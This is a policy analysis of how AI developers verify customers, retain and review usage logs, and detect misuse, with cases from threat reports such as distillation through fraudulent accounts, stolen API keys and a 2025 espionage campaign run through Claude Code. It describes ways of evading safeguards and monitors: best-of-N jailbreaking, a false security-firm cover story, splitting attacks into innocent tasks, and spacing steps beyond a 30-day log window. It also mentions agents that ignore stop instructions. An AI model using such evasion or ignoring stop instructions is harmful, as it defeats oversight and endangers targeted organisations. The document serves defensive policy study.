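Knowing the customer's identity also helps when a request looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 life-science research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that safe access to such material requires retained data and information about the account and its institution.

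But a check reveals little about intent. An employee with a genuine passport can still turn against the bank, and a customer may not keep to the use they stated. The check also doesn't show who will control the account later. In one case in the September report, criminals stole an API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Throughout that time, the check would still have correctly identified the original customer.

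The check also does not cover the conduct of a firm's end users. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's process verified organisations and not individual users. She called it a "baby step" and advised businesses to monitor every interaction with the model themselves. Identity checks cannot replace this monitoring, but the developer can use them to identify which organisation should be doing it.

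### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

The clearest failure of identity controls involves distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to do it with Claude and refuses to sell access in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese labs had nevertheless made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In one case, a reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

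By September, the numbers were much larger. These are the main campaigns that Anthropic described in its later report:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
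| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Together these total about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. The two totals cover different periods, and some of the increase may reflect better detection, so comparing them doesn't show how fast copying grew. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. That is far more than most people would type, but a business that connects its software to Claude could easily send as many.

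Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in people believing its account. ThePrint presented the September figures as allegations. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* reports that China had already rejected similar US claims as groundless in April. Anthropic's counts are still the best available evidence, since it can see the traffic, and it says it traced some of the February accounts to named staff at the labs. Its request counts are probably more reliable than its judgements about who was behind the requests.

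The operators used both false identities and credentials stolen from real customers. Anthropic says they most often exploited accounts for education, start-ups and security research, and that it strengthened verification for all three. The abuse of security research accounts should worry anyone who runs a trusted-access program, because impostors have most to gain from a status that earns extra trust.

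However, these cases are a poor test of a full KYC check. Anthropic was asking for identity documents in only a small number of cases, so most of the fraudulent accounts probably never had to provide them. The controls that failed were lighter, and the companies evading them had plenty of money and staff. A live photo and an ownership check would have raised the operators' costs, but would not have helped much where they had stolen a real customer's key.

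Anthropic found the campaigns by monitoring patterns across many accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Monitoring may not end misuse if the people responsible can open new accounts. In this case, the developer's ability to see activity across customers mattered most, though deployers could have helped with the stolen keys by noticing use that none of their staff could explain.

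### Checking everyone or only some customers

A developer can check every customer or only those who want risky capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both check selectively. If Anthropic sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can also demand identification and ban accounts that don't provide it.

Selective checks make sense if the danger is concentrated in a few capabilities, such as those in OpenAI's Red tier. Most customers want help with ordinary work, and a developer that asks all of them for a passport spends money, collects sensitive documents and turns some honest people away.

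The copying campaigns are the best argument for checking customers more widely, because the labs mainly used models that anyone could buy. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, the strongest public model, but gave up after the safeguards hindered it. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and a rival developer's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Strict controls on the top tier therefore worked fairly well, but they shifted some of the copying to other models.

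Universal checks would also make it harder to run thousands of accounts. If every account had needed a different person's ID, as under OpenAI's current limit, the operators in the February report would have needed about 24,000 IDs. Under the 2025 limit of one organisation every 90 days, about 6,000 IDs could have opened 24,000 accounts over a year. A well-funded lab might obtain either number, but a small criminal group probably couldn't.

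A sensible compromise is to check everyone who wants a restricted capability, and to check ordinary customers only when their use becomes very large or looks suspicious. Most people would then avoid the check, but the developer would have to rely on its monitoring to decide who must show identification. Anyone who misuses a model quietly and in small amounts could go unchecked.

### The evidence from banking

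Banks have been checking every customer for much longer. US banks verify who their customers are, watch transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, but the results are discouraging. In *Anti-money laundering*, Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that money-laundering controls as a whole have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals.

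These estimates are rough because nobody has good data on how much money criminals make. They also cover the entire system, including investigation and confiscation, so they don't show how much KYC contributes. Measuring success by money recovered also leaves out crimes that people never attempted because they expected to be caught. Even so, Pol's figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the controls to look cheap for what they achieve.

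For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 banks. They spent a total of about $2.4 billion a year and employed about 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering and sanctions compliance. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and the 4% understates the reports' value because an investigator may use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, a small company that wants model access could not afford a system like this.

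*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports a direct test of identity checks by firms that set up companies for clients. International standards call for these firms to identify their clients. The researchers posed as customers who wanted untraceable companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to providers in about 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the provider didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Reminding providers of the rules did not make them more likely to comply.

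This result suggests that some companies with valid registration numbers have owners whom nobody has identified, so an AI developer that relies on the registration won't know who owns those companies either. It also shows how badly people may carry out checks when being strict loses them business. Egan and Heim found a similar pattern in banking, where reporting rose only after regulators began to impose penalties. AI developers have so far designed and enforced most of their own checks.

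The comparison with banking is weaker in other respects. Money laundering involves so many transactions that stopping a tiny fraction of them makes little difference, whereas stopping a single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could justify extensive customer checks. A developer also has far fewer applicants for a restricted model than a bank has account holders, so it can look at each one more closely.

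On the other hand, the law applies to almost every bank, while someone rejected by one AI developer may be able to use another with weaker checks or download an open-weight model. Banking therefore gives little reason to expect much from a cheap identity check on every customer. It is less informative about a careful check on a few thousand customers, which is more like a security clearance than a bank's check on a new account holder.

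### The unfinished US rule

The US government came close to requiring cloud companies to run KYC checks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers who rent computing infrastructure from US companies. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 extended the planned rules to cover foreign resellers and the training of large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Commerce published the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), in January 2024.

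Each cloud provider would have needed a written program for identifying foreign customers, similar to a bank's. It would also have had to verify anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it, according to the National Law Review. That would fill the ownership gap in the developers' own checks. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Providers and resellers would have certified their compliance every year, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

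i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the rule's scope was incoherent and that the rule didn't make clear enough what a compliant program would involve. It also said the rule didn't account for how little some providers know about the final customer. This last objection is fair when customers buy through a reseller, and model developers have the same problem when customers reach them through another company's platform.

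Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce has not issued a final rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the proposal as still "processing consultation". Even if finalized, the rule would cover the rental of computing power, not ordinary questions to a finished model.

Two bills in Congress come closer to covering model access, but neither would create a general duty to check customers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January to let Commerce regulate remote access to export-controlled technology. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). If the bill becomes law and Commerce requires licences for remote access, providers will need to know which customers the licences cover.

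The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, responds directly to model copying. It would have the government identify foreign companies that copy US models or supply fraudulent accounts, publish a list of the copiers and consider sanctions. It counts evading a developer's identity checks as one sign of an attack, but doesn't require developers to check identities. A House committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) supports the bill but notes that it doesn't settle whether antitrust and privacy law may prevent developers from sharing what they know. Without such sharing, someone banned by one company can start again at another.

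On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority, because the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

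Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce relaxed the order on June 26 for selected organisations using Mythos 5 and withdrew it on June 30. Missing information about customers had helped turn a restriction on some people into a blanket denial that lasted 18 days, with exceptions only for those organisations from June 26.

The identity checks that developers use today would not fully solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a driver's licence instead of a passport, and a licence usually doesn't show nationality. A company's registration number doesn't show its staff's citizenship either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality. If the customer is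 a bank with thousands of employees, the developer would probably have to rely on the bank's records and on its ability to block people who aren't allowed access.

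## Choosing how logs are kept and who reviews them

Once a developer has approved a bank, the two must agree on who keeps the record of what the bank's staff and agents ask the model to do. By default, the developer keeps it for about a month. OpenAI, for example, stores logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or it needs to protect someone from harm. Customers with strict duties of confidentiality often arrange zero data retention (ZDR) instead. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that traditional ZDR left gaps in their monitoring, and each designed a replacement.

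### Why one request at a time is not enough

Under traditional zero data retention (ZDR), automated checks screen each request and the developer then discards the text. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example of what this can miss. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from a student or a system administrator, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

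Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of rewordings of the same prompt until the model answers one. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 300 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a developer can notice hundreds of blocked requests from one account without keeping their text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks even for ZDR customers, so it could count their blocked requests. Houze's example is a better argument for keeping the text, because every request in it might pass the check, leaving no blocked requests to count.

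Detecting stolen credentials sometimes requires reading the content of requests and responses. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials taken from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. A sudden jump in volume is visible without any text. But if a careful thief kept the volume normal, only the content would reveal the theft. For example, a key that a bank has always used to draft letters might be used to generate exploit code.

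Attackers can also divide the work among software agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Agents can also cause trouble that nobody intended. OpenAI wants to catch agents that carry on after their user has told them to stop, but a check can't do this if it covers only the action and not the earlier instruction.

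Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The developer and the customer therefore have to settle what the system retains, who holds it and who may read it.

### One pattern under ZDR and under the 30-day rule

Suppose someone uses a bank's AI account in three sessions over ten days to ask which flaws affect a certain file-transfer program, how to keep remote access to a server, and which security tools would detect that access.

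Under ZDR with per-request checks, each request probably passes and the developer discards the text. The developer then has three clean results and can't reread the conversations. The bank could find the pattern if it kept its own logs and built its own detection system. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, but a bank without those logs and that system won't notice the pattern either.

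Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. It now requires prompts to these models and their responses to be stored for at least 30 days, whichever platform the customer uses. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and would create elevated risk if misused. So far, these are Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Older models are exempt. A bank could turn on retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others on Anthropic's own platform, but it needed a separate subscription on Microsoft's cloud. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

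With 30 days of logs, Anthropic's software can compare the bank's three conversations and flag them. One of a small group of approved reviewers may then read them, and a tamper-proof log records the access. The reviewer can see that the questions together form a plan, and Anthropic can suspend the account. But the reviewer can't tell whether the bank has hired a team to test that server.

Anthropic deletes unflagged data after 30 days unless the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. A patient attacker could therefore defeat the system by waiting more than a month between steps, as long as no step raised a flag.

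### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted by Axios, it admitted that the rule posed risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. It still considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

About a week after that report, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts that many businesses had declined to use Fable 5, and that a day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg revealed Anthropic's plan to soften the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, had also refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic confirmed the change on September 1. *Anthropic Drops Data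 Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise* (Willing, 2026) attributes it to pushback from companies that had difficulty using the models with sensitive information.

According to Anthropic, many of these companies generally understood the value of monitoring, but those in regulated industries often couldn't send the data to another company. A business that adds a new "trusted data vendor" has to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Help Net Security reported that eight members of a security group for large US financial institutions spent months with Anthropic working out who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

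The result was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later on 5.2. Customers could use ZDR for their own internal applications, and the makers of some products built on Claude could extend it to eligible business customers. Anthropic still applied its usage policy and real-time checks to all this traffic and could withdraw the arrangement, including for misuse.

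This concession makes it harder to accept Anthropic's claim that retention was essential. Within about three weeks of making that claim, the company had agreed that some customers could go without retention for months. It may have judged that established companies posed little risk for that long, particularly as Fable still passed dangerous questions to a weaker model. It may also have worried about losing these customers to OpenAI.

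Anthropic still relies on stored logs. The 30-day rule remains the default for customers without an exemption. As The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* points out, EFS also requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. EFS mainly changes where the data is stored and who reads it.

### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Under EFS, the bank can keep the logs in its own cloud account and decide who can access them. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.

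When the software connects the bank's three conversations, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank can retrieve this from its storage or through an API and add it to its security team's existing alert system. Pogorelec explains that a Safety Case includes no prompts or responses, so a bank analyst has to find the conversations in the bank's own logs. The analyst can then identify the employee and ask whether anyone ordered a test of that server. A reviewer at Anthropic could have read the same conversations but would have had to ask the bank for those details.

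Customers choose separately whether to store their own logs, hold their own keys and have fully automated review. A bank that chooses only to store its own logs would presumably still allow Anthropic's staff to review some flagged content. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data inside its own environment.

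OpenAI's Private Safety Processing starts much the same way. In the version for ZDR customers, the bank keeps the text on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. In another version, OpenAI stores the text but the customer controls the encryption keys. The bank receives the full alert in both cases. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives only the alert's category and severity. For example, OpenAI would learn that the bank's account had produced a serious cyber alert, but not which server or program was involved.

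OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. If the bank disagrees, it can appeal and share the relevant conversations. An authorised penetration test and a real intrusion might produce the same category and severity, so an innocent bank may have to show OpenAI some of the text it wanted to keep private. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes one exception to the promise of no retention. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

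The table compares the four arrangements. In each of them, the bank can also cut off its own employees.

| | ZDR with per-request checks | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Developer keeps none | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | With the customer under ZDR, otherwise with OpenAI |
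| Who holds the keys | No stored text to encrypt | Provider; eligible customers can add their own | Customer, if it chooses | Customer |
| Who gets the alert | Developer, for single requests only | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who can suspend the account | Developer | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic for what its real-time checks find; its role after a flag is not stated | OpenAI |
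| Who pays | Developer for the checks; customer for any logs of its own | Provider for storage and review | Customer for storage and reviewers; Anthropic charges nothing | Customer for its own storage and investigations; OpenAI's charges not stated |

In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS reversed their positions. A bank that uses it with fully automated review holds both the case and the alert, while OpenAI now insists on being told about suspicious activity.

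### Thieves, rogue employees and dishonest customers

How much this difference matters depends on who is misusing the model. An outside thief with the bank's credentials is the easiest case for EFS, because the bank is also a victim and wants to stop the attack. It can check whether its staff made the requests and cancel the stolen key within minutes. Under traditional ZDR, the bank's main clue might be an unexpected bill. Retained logs would probably have helped with the stolen key in Anthropic's September report, since criminals used it for about three weeks, which fits inside a 30-day window.

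The bank does have to have analysts on duty at all hours, though. If an EFS flag arrives at midnight and the analysts start at nine, a thief whose model works as fast as the quickest one in the Zero Energy test would have time to finish. OpenAI's design has an advantage because OpenAI also gets the alert and could suspend the account overnight.

A thief with keys from ten companies is harder to catch. When Anthropic holds the logs, it can compare traffic from different customers. If each customer holds its own, Anthropic's software might be able to check only one set at a time. Anthropic doesn't say in its EFS announcement whether the software can link different companies' accounts. OpenAI has the same problem, since it wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts while leaving the text with each customer. If neither system can link accounts, leaving logs with customers sacrifices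 one of the main benefits of monitoring by the developer.

The bank is also well placed to investigate a rogue employee, because it knows the person's job and can check their email and building access. But the rogue employee may be on the security team, whose members have the best reason to use a model's cyber abilities and may also run the log storage and answer the alerts. A bank that uses EFS should therefore prevent anyone who uses the model for security work from deleting its logs or closing an alert about their own activity. With 30-day retention, Anthropic's reviewers provide an independent check. Private Safety Processing provides a weaker one. A rogue analyst can dismiss the bank's copy of an alert, but OpenAI still has the alert's category and severity.

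Suppose the customer is a front company that wants to break into other firms' networks. With 30-day retention, Anthropic can read the flagged conversations and ban the company before it realises anyone has noticed. With EFS, the software sends the Safety Case to the front company, so the company learns which activity attracted attention and can change its methods. US banks avoid this problem when they report suspicious transactions, because the law forbids them to tell the customer about the report.

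Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it also learns that a flag exists, and Pogorelec's account of the beta doesn't mention it. If Anthropic doesn't learn of flags, EFS adds almost no protection against a dishonest customer beyond the checks that already screen each request. A customer that controls the storage and the keys might also delete its logs or stop the software from reading them. Anthropic could cut off any customer whose logs go missing, but it doesn't describe such a rule in the announcement.

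Anthropic therefore has to keep dishonest customers from joining EFS. It uses an application form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, to confirm eligibility, and filling it in does not guarantee access. But Anthropic's published identity checks don't mention ownership, so a well-disguised front company might pass them.

OpenAI would at least find out something was wrong. One alert proves little, but OpenAI would have good reason to suspend a customer that refused to explain a series of severe ones. But the front company could claim to be running authorised tests and share only the conversations that supported its story.

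OpenAI's current documentation says that it may withdraw ZDR on particular models from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its systems flag and let its staff read it. A milder arrangement, Private Retention, stores encrypted content on OpenAI's infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before using either one, so a front company would have time to stop or move elsewhere, but it would still lose the secrecy that made the account useful.

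These differences affect how carefully a developer has to choose its customers. With EFS, Anthropic needs to be confident from the start that a customer is honest and will deal with its alerts, because Anthropic may hear nothing more. OpenAI can take somewhat more risk on a customer it knows less well if it uses Private Safety Processing.

### What storage and review cost

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and leaves its API prices unchanged. A customer that stores its own logs pays its cloud provider for the storage, for reading and writing the data, and for moving it out of the provider's network.

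These charges are probably small. Suppose a bank makes a million requests a day, and each request and its response take up 100 kilobytes. The bank would collect about 3 terabytes of logs in 30 days. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $60 a month. Even if the other charges raised the total to $600, that would be a minor expense for a bank.

Analysts cost much more than storage. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs at least four full-time analysts to keep one on duty at all times, and about five after allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $150,000 a year, five cost $750,000, or about 1,000 times the cost of the storage in this example. A large bank already has analysts working at night and can add the alerts to their queue. A start-up with three employees could not afford constant monitoring unless it paid an outside firm to watch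 the alerts.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic or the cloud provider does this work, although the customer may have to pay lawyers to revise its contracts. Gogia said of OpenAI's system that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it, and the same applies to EFS. An attack launched from the customer's account may mostly hurt other companies, so the customer has a reason to spend too little on review, as TD Bank did.

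### What is in use and what remains unclear

Both systems were available in some form by December 2026. *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported on November 24 that Anthropic had deployed EFS to its first customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) described the release as a public beta. Customers could use it through Anthropic, Amazon and Google, but Microsoft's platform did not yet support it.

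OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout in September, along with a technical white paper. By late November, its documentation listed the system as an option for approved customers and referred them to the white paper and a setup guide. ZDR customers who wanted GPT-6 Cyber had to use it. The system does not cover functions such as file storage and fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data), because they aren't eligible for ZDR.

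The least understood part of both systems is how the software reads text that the companies say their staff can't see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses that promising that employees can't see the text is different from promising that the companies' systems can't. Software has to unlock the text to scan it.

An older OpenAI product shows how customer-held keys can work. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains that the customer keeps a master key in its own cloud, and OpenAI never sees it. OpenAI encrypts the data with other keys, which are then encrypted with the master key. To read the data, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to decrypt the relevant key, then uses that key to decrypt the data. The customer can therefore control when OpenAI's systems read the text, but those systems do see it once they have the key. Private Safety Processing may use a different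 method.

A stricter design would stop even the company that runs the software from reading the data it processes. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two tools for this. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed-off part of a chip, and remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Tetali argues that such tools give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. A bank that has checked one version of the program has no assurance about the next, and whoever decides an appeal eventually has to read the text.

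In early September, neither company had disclosed the specific criteria its software used to classify activity as a cyberattack or as unsafe, or published an independent audit of the software's design. Their announcements also don't include a false-alarm rate, so a bank can't work out how many analysts it needs. Nor do they include the usual delay between a suspicious request and the alert, so the bank can't tell whether its analysts would hear of an attack in time to stop it.

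## What the record shows about monitoring and misuse

Until developers publish false-alarm rates and alert times, a bank has to judge monitoring mostly by the misuse already caught. Developers describe their successes in threat reports, while news stories and lawsuits reveal some of what they missed. Monitoring reduces harm only if it detects misuse, detection stops the people responsible, and total harm falls even though those people can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. Plenty of evidence shows that monitoring detects misuse, but very little addresses its effect on total harm.

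### What developers have caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included Russian-speaking spies, two undergraduates in China and a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites.

The spies' case shows why a developer's ability to see how its model is used can be valuable. They used Claude to check whether security products recognised their malware and to rebuild it until those products no longer did. Anthropic could see this work in progress, whereas a victim's antivirus software could examine only the finished program, which the group had designed to evade detection.

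Some leads on misuse come from outside the logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic found one pro-Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. A bank that watches only its own logs wouldn't get such tips unless the developer passed them on.

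These cases from the September report show how much some operations had done before Anthropic stopped them:

| Operation | What it had done | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Used one stolen API key for about three weeks; took over a terabyte of data from one company | Banned accounts; worked with authorities and victims |
| One French-speaking political hacker | Ran for a month on stolen keys; got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Disrupted the activity; strengthened safeguards |
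| French advertising agency | Published at least 8,913 articles, mostly with little real audience | Banned the account and organisation; added detection methods |
| Propaganda operation in the Central African Republic | Broadcast daily on an FM station | Removed the account and organisation; automated detection of similar operations |
| One fake-news producer in Bangladesh | Used 29 accounts to invent at least 300 stories | Banned the accounts; expected attempts to return |

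The advertising agency's network ran for at least 11 weeks before Anthropic disrupted it, though Anthropic says it acted early, before the network could build a real audience. The sites were already publishing near-identical articles within minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. A former editor-in-chief at a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write news articles, spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the country's election on September 28, 2025. Given the same December cutoff, Anthropic banned that account at least two months after the vote.

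Hackers leave even less time for detection. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that detects such a group within a week has done well by the standards of these reports, but by then the first victims have already lost their data.

OpenAI and Google report similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams and several covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, and a group of Chinese-language accounts that the company banned after they sought help with phishing. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were using AI to speed up research on their targets, deception and malware development. By May, its *GTIG AI Threat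 Tracker* (2026) was describing "industrial-scale" use. Part of that change may be that Google was looking harder, but one would not expect these findings if monitoring were driving attackers away from AI.

All three companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical of misuse. The reports therefore show that developers can catch capable, well-organised users, but not what share they catch, because nobody can count the users who go undetected.

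### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025. It had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

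The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. They also split the campaign into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

Monitoring worked here in two ways. Anthropic recognised a campaign in a series of ordinary-looking tasks, which supports its case for monitoring across sessions, and the warnings gave victims a chance to limit the damage. But Anthropic detected the campaign after some of the break-ins had happened. Customer vetting might have exposed the attackers' cover story, though well-resourced spies could have used a front company or a stolen account instead.

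The bans did not stop the method from spreading. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the system needed for such attacks. Some of this would have happened anyway, because other people were building similar tools. Still, stopping one group early gives a developer little lasting protection if others can copy the approach within a year.

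### What happens after a ban

A ban works best against someone who has only one way to reach a capable model. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, and Anthropic expected more to follow. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, had returned. Its operators were now using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently intending to make the videos with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. Each developer then sees only some of the steps, and a ban by one of them may delay the attacker only briefly.

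Stolen keys weaken bans further. When ShinyHunters affiliates obtained a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched to those keys for their own attacks. The victim then paid for the AI use, and the traffic appeared to be the victim's. Cancelling the keys ended that access, but criminal brokers sell others, and resellers replace keys as they run out.

Criminals who buy access in this market can be cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details. Someone who has to buy from sellers like this is worse off than someone with an ordinary subscription, so bans may discourage casual offenders, even if a determined group accepts them as routine.

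In the thefts by ShinyHunters and by another group that targeted AI companies, all the keys came from Anthropic's customers, who had often left them exposed in public code, apps or websites. A deployer that secures its keys and notices unexpected use can prevent this kind of misuse. This is some of the best evidence for asking deployers about self-monitoring, but it supports asking about basic account security at least as much.

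Google reported a more encouraging result in May 2026. It said it had discovered an exploit, probably developed with AI, for a previously unknown flaw, and that an attacker had planned to use it widely. Google thinks the discovery may have prevented the attack. Finding an exploit and fixing the flaw protects potential victims from everyone who might use it, whichever model wrote it, whereas banning an account protects them only from that account.

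### Why banned accounts are a poor measure

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned others in the same period, but chose these because it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. The sample is useful for its intended purpose, learning how attackers use AI, but it can't show whether misuse fell over the year, although developers often present bans as evidence of progress.

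Even a complete count of bans couldn't show whether misuse is rising or falling, because the count also depends on the share of misuse that the developer catches. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model in one year, and the developer catches and bans 30% of them, or 300. The next year, 800 accounts misuse the model, but better software catches 60%, so the developer bans 480. Misuse has fallen by 20% while bans have risen by 60%. A developer that cut its monitoring budget would report fewer bans and might appear to have reduced misuse.

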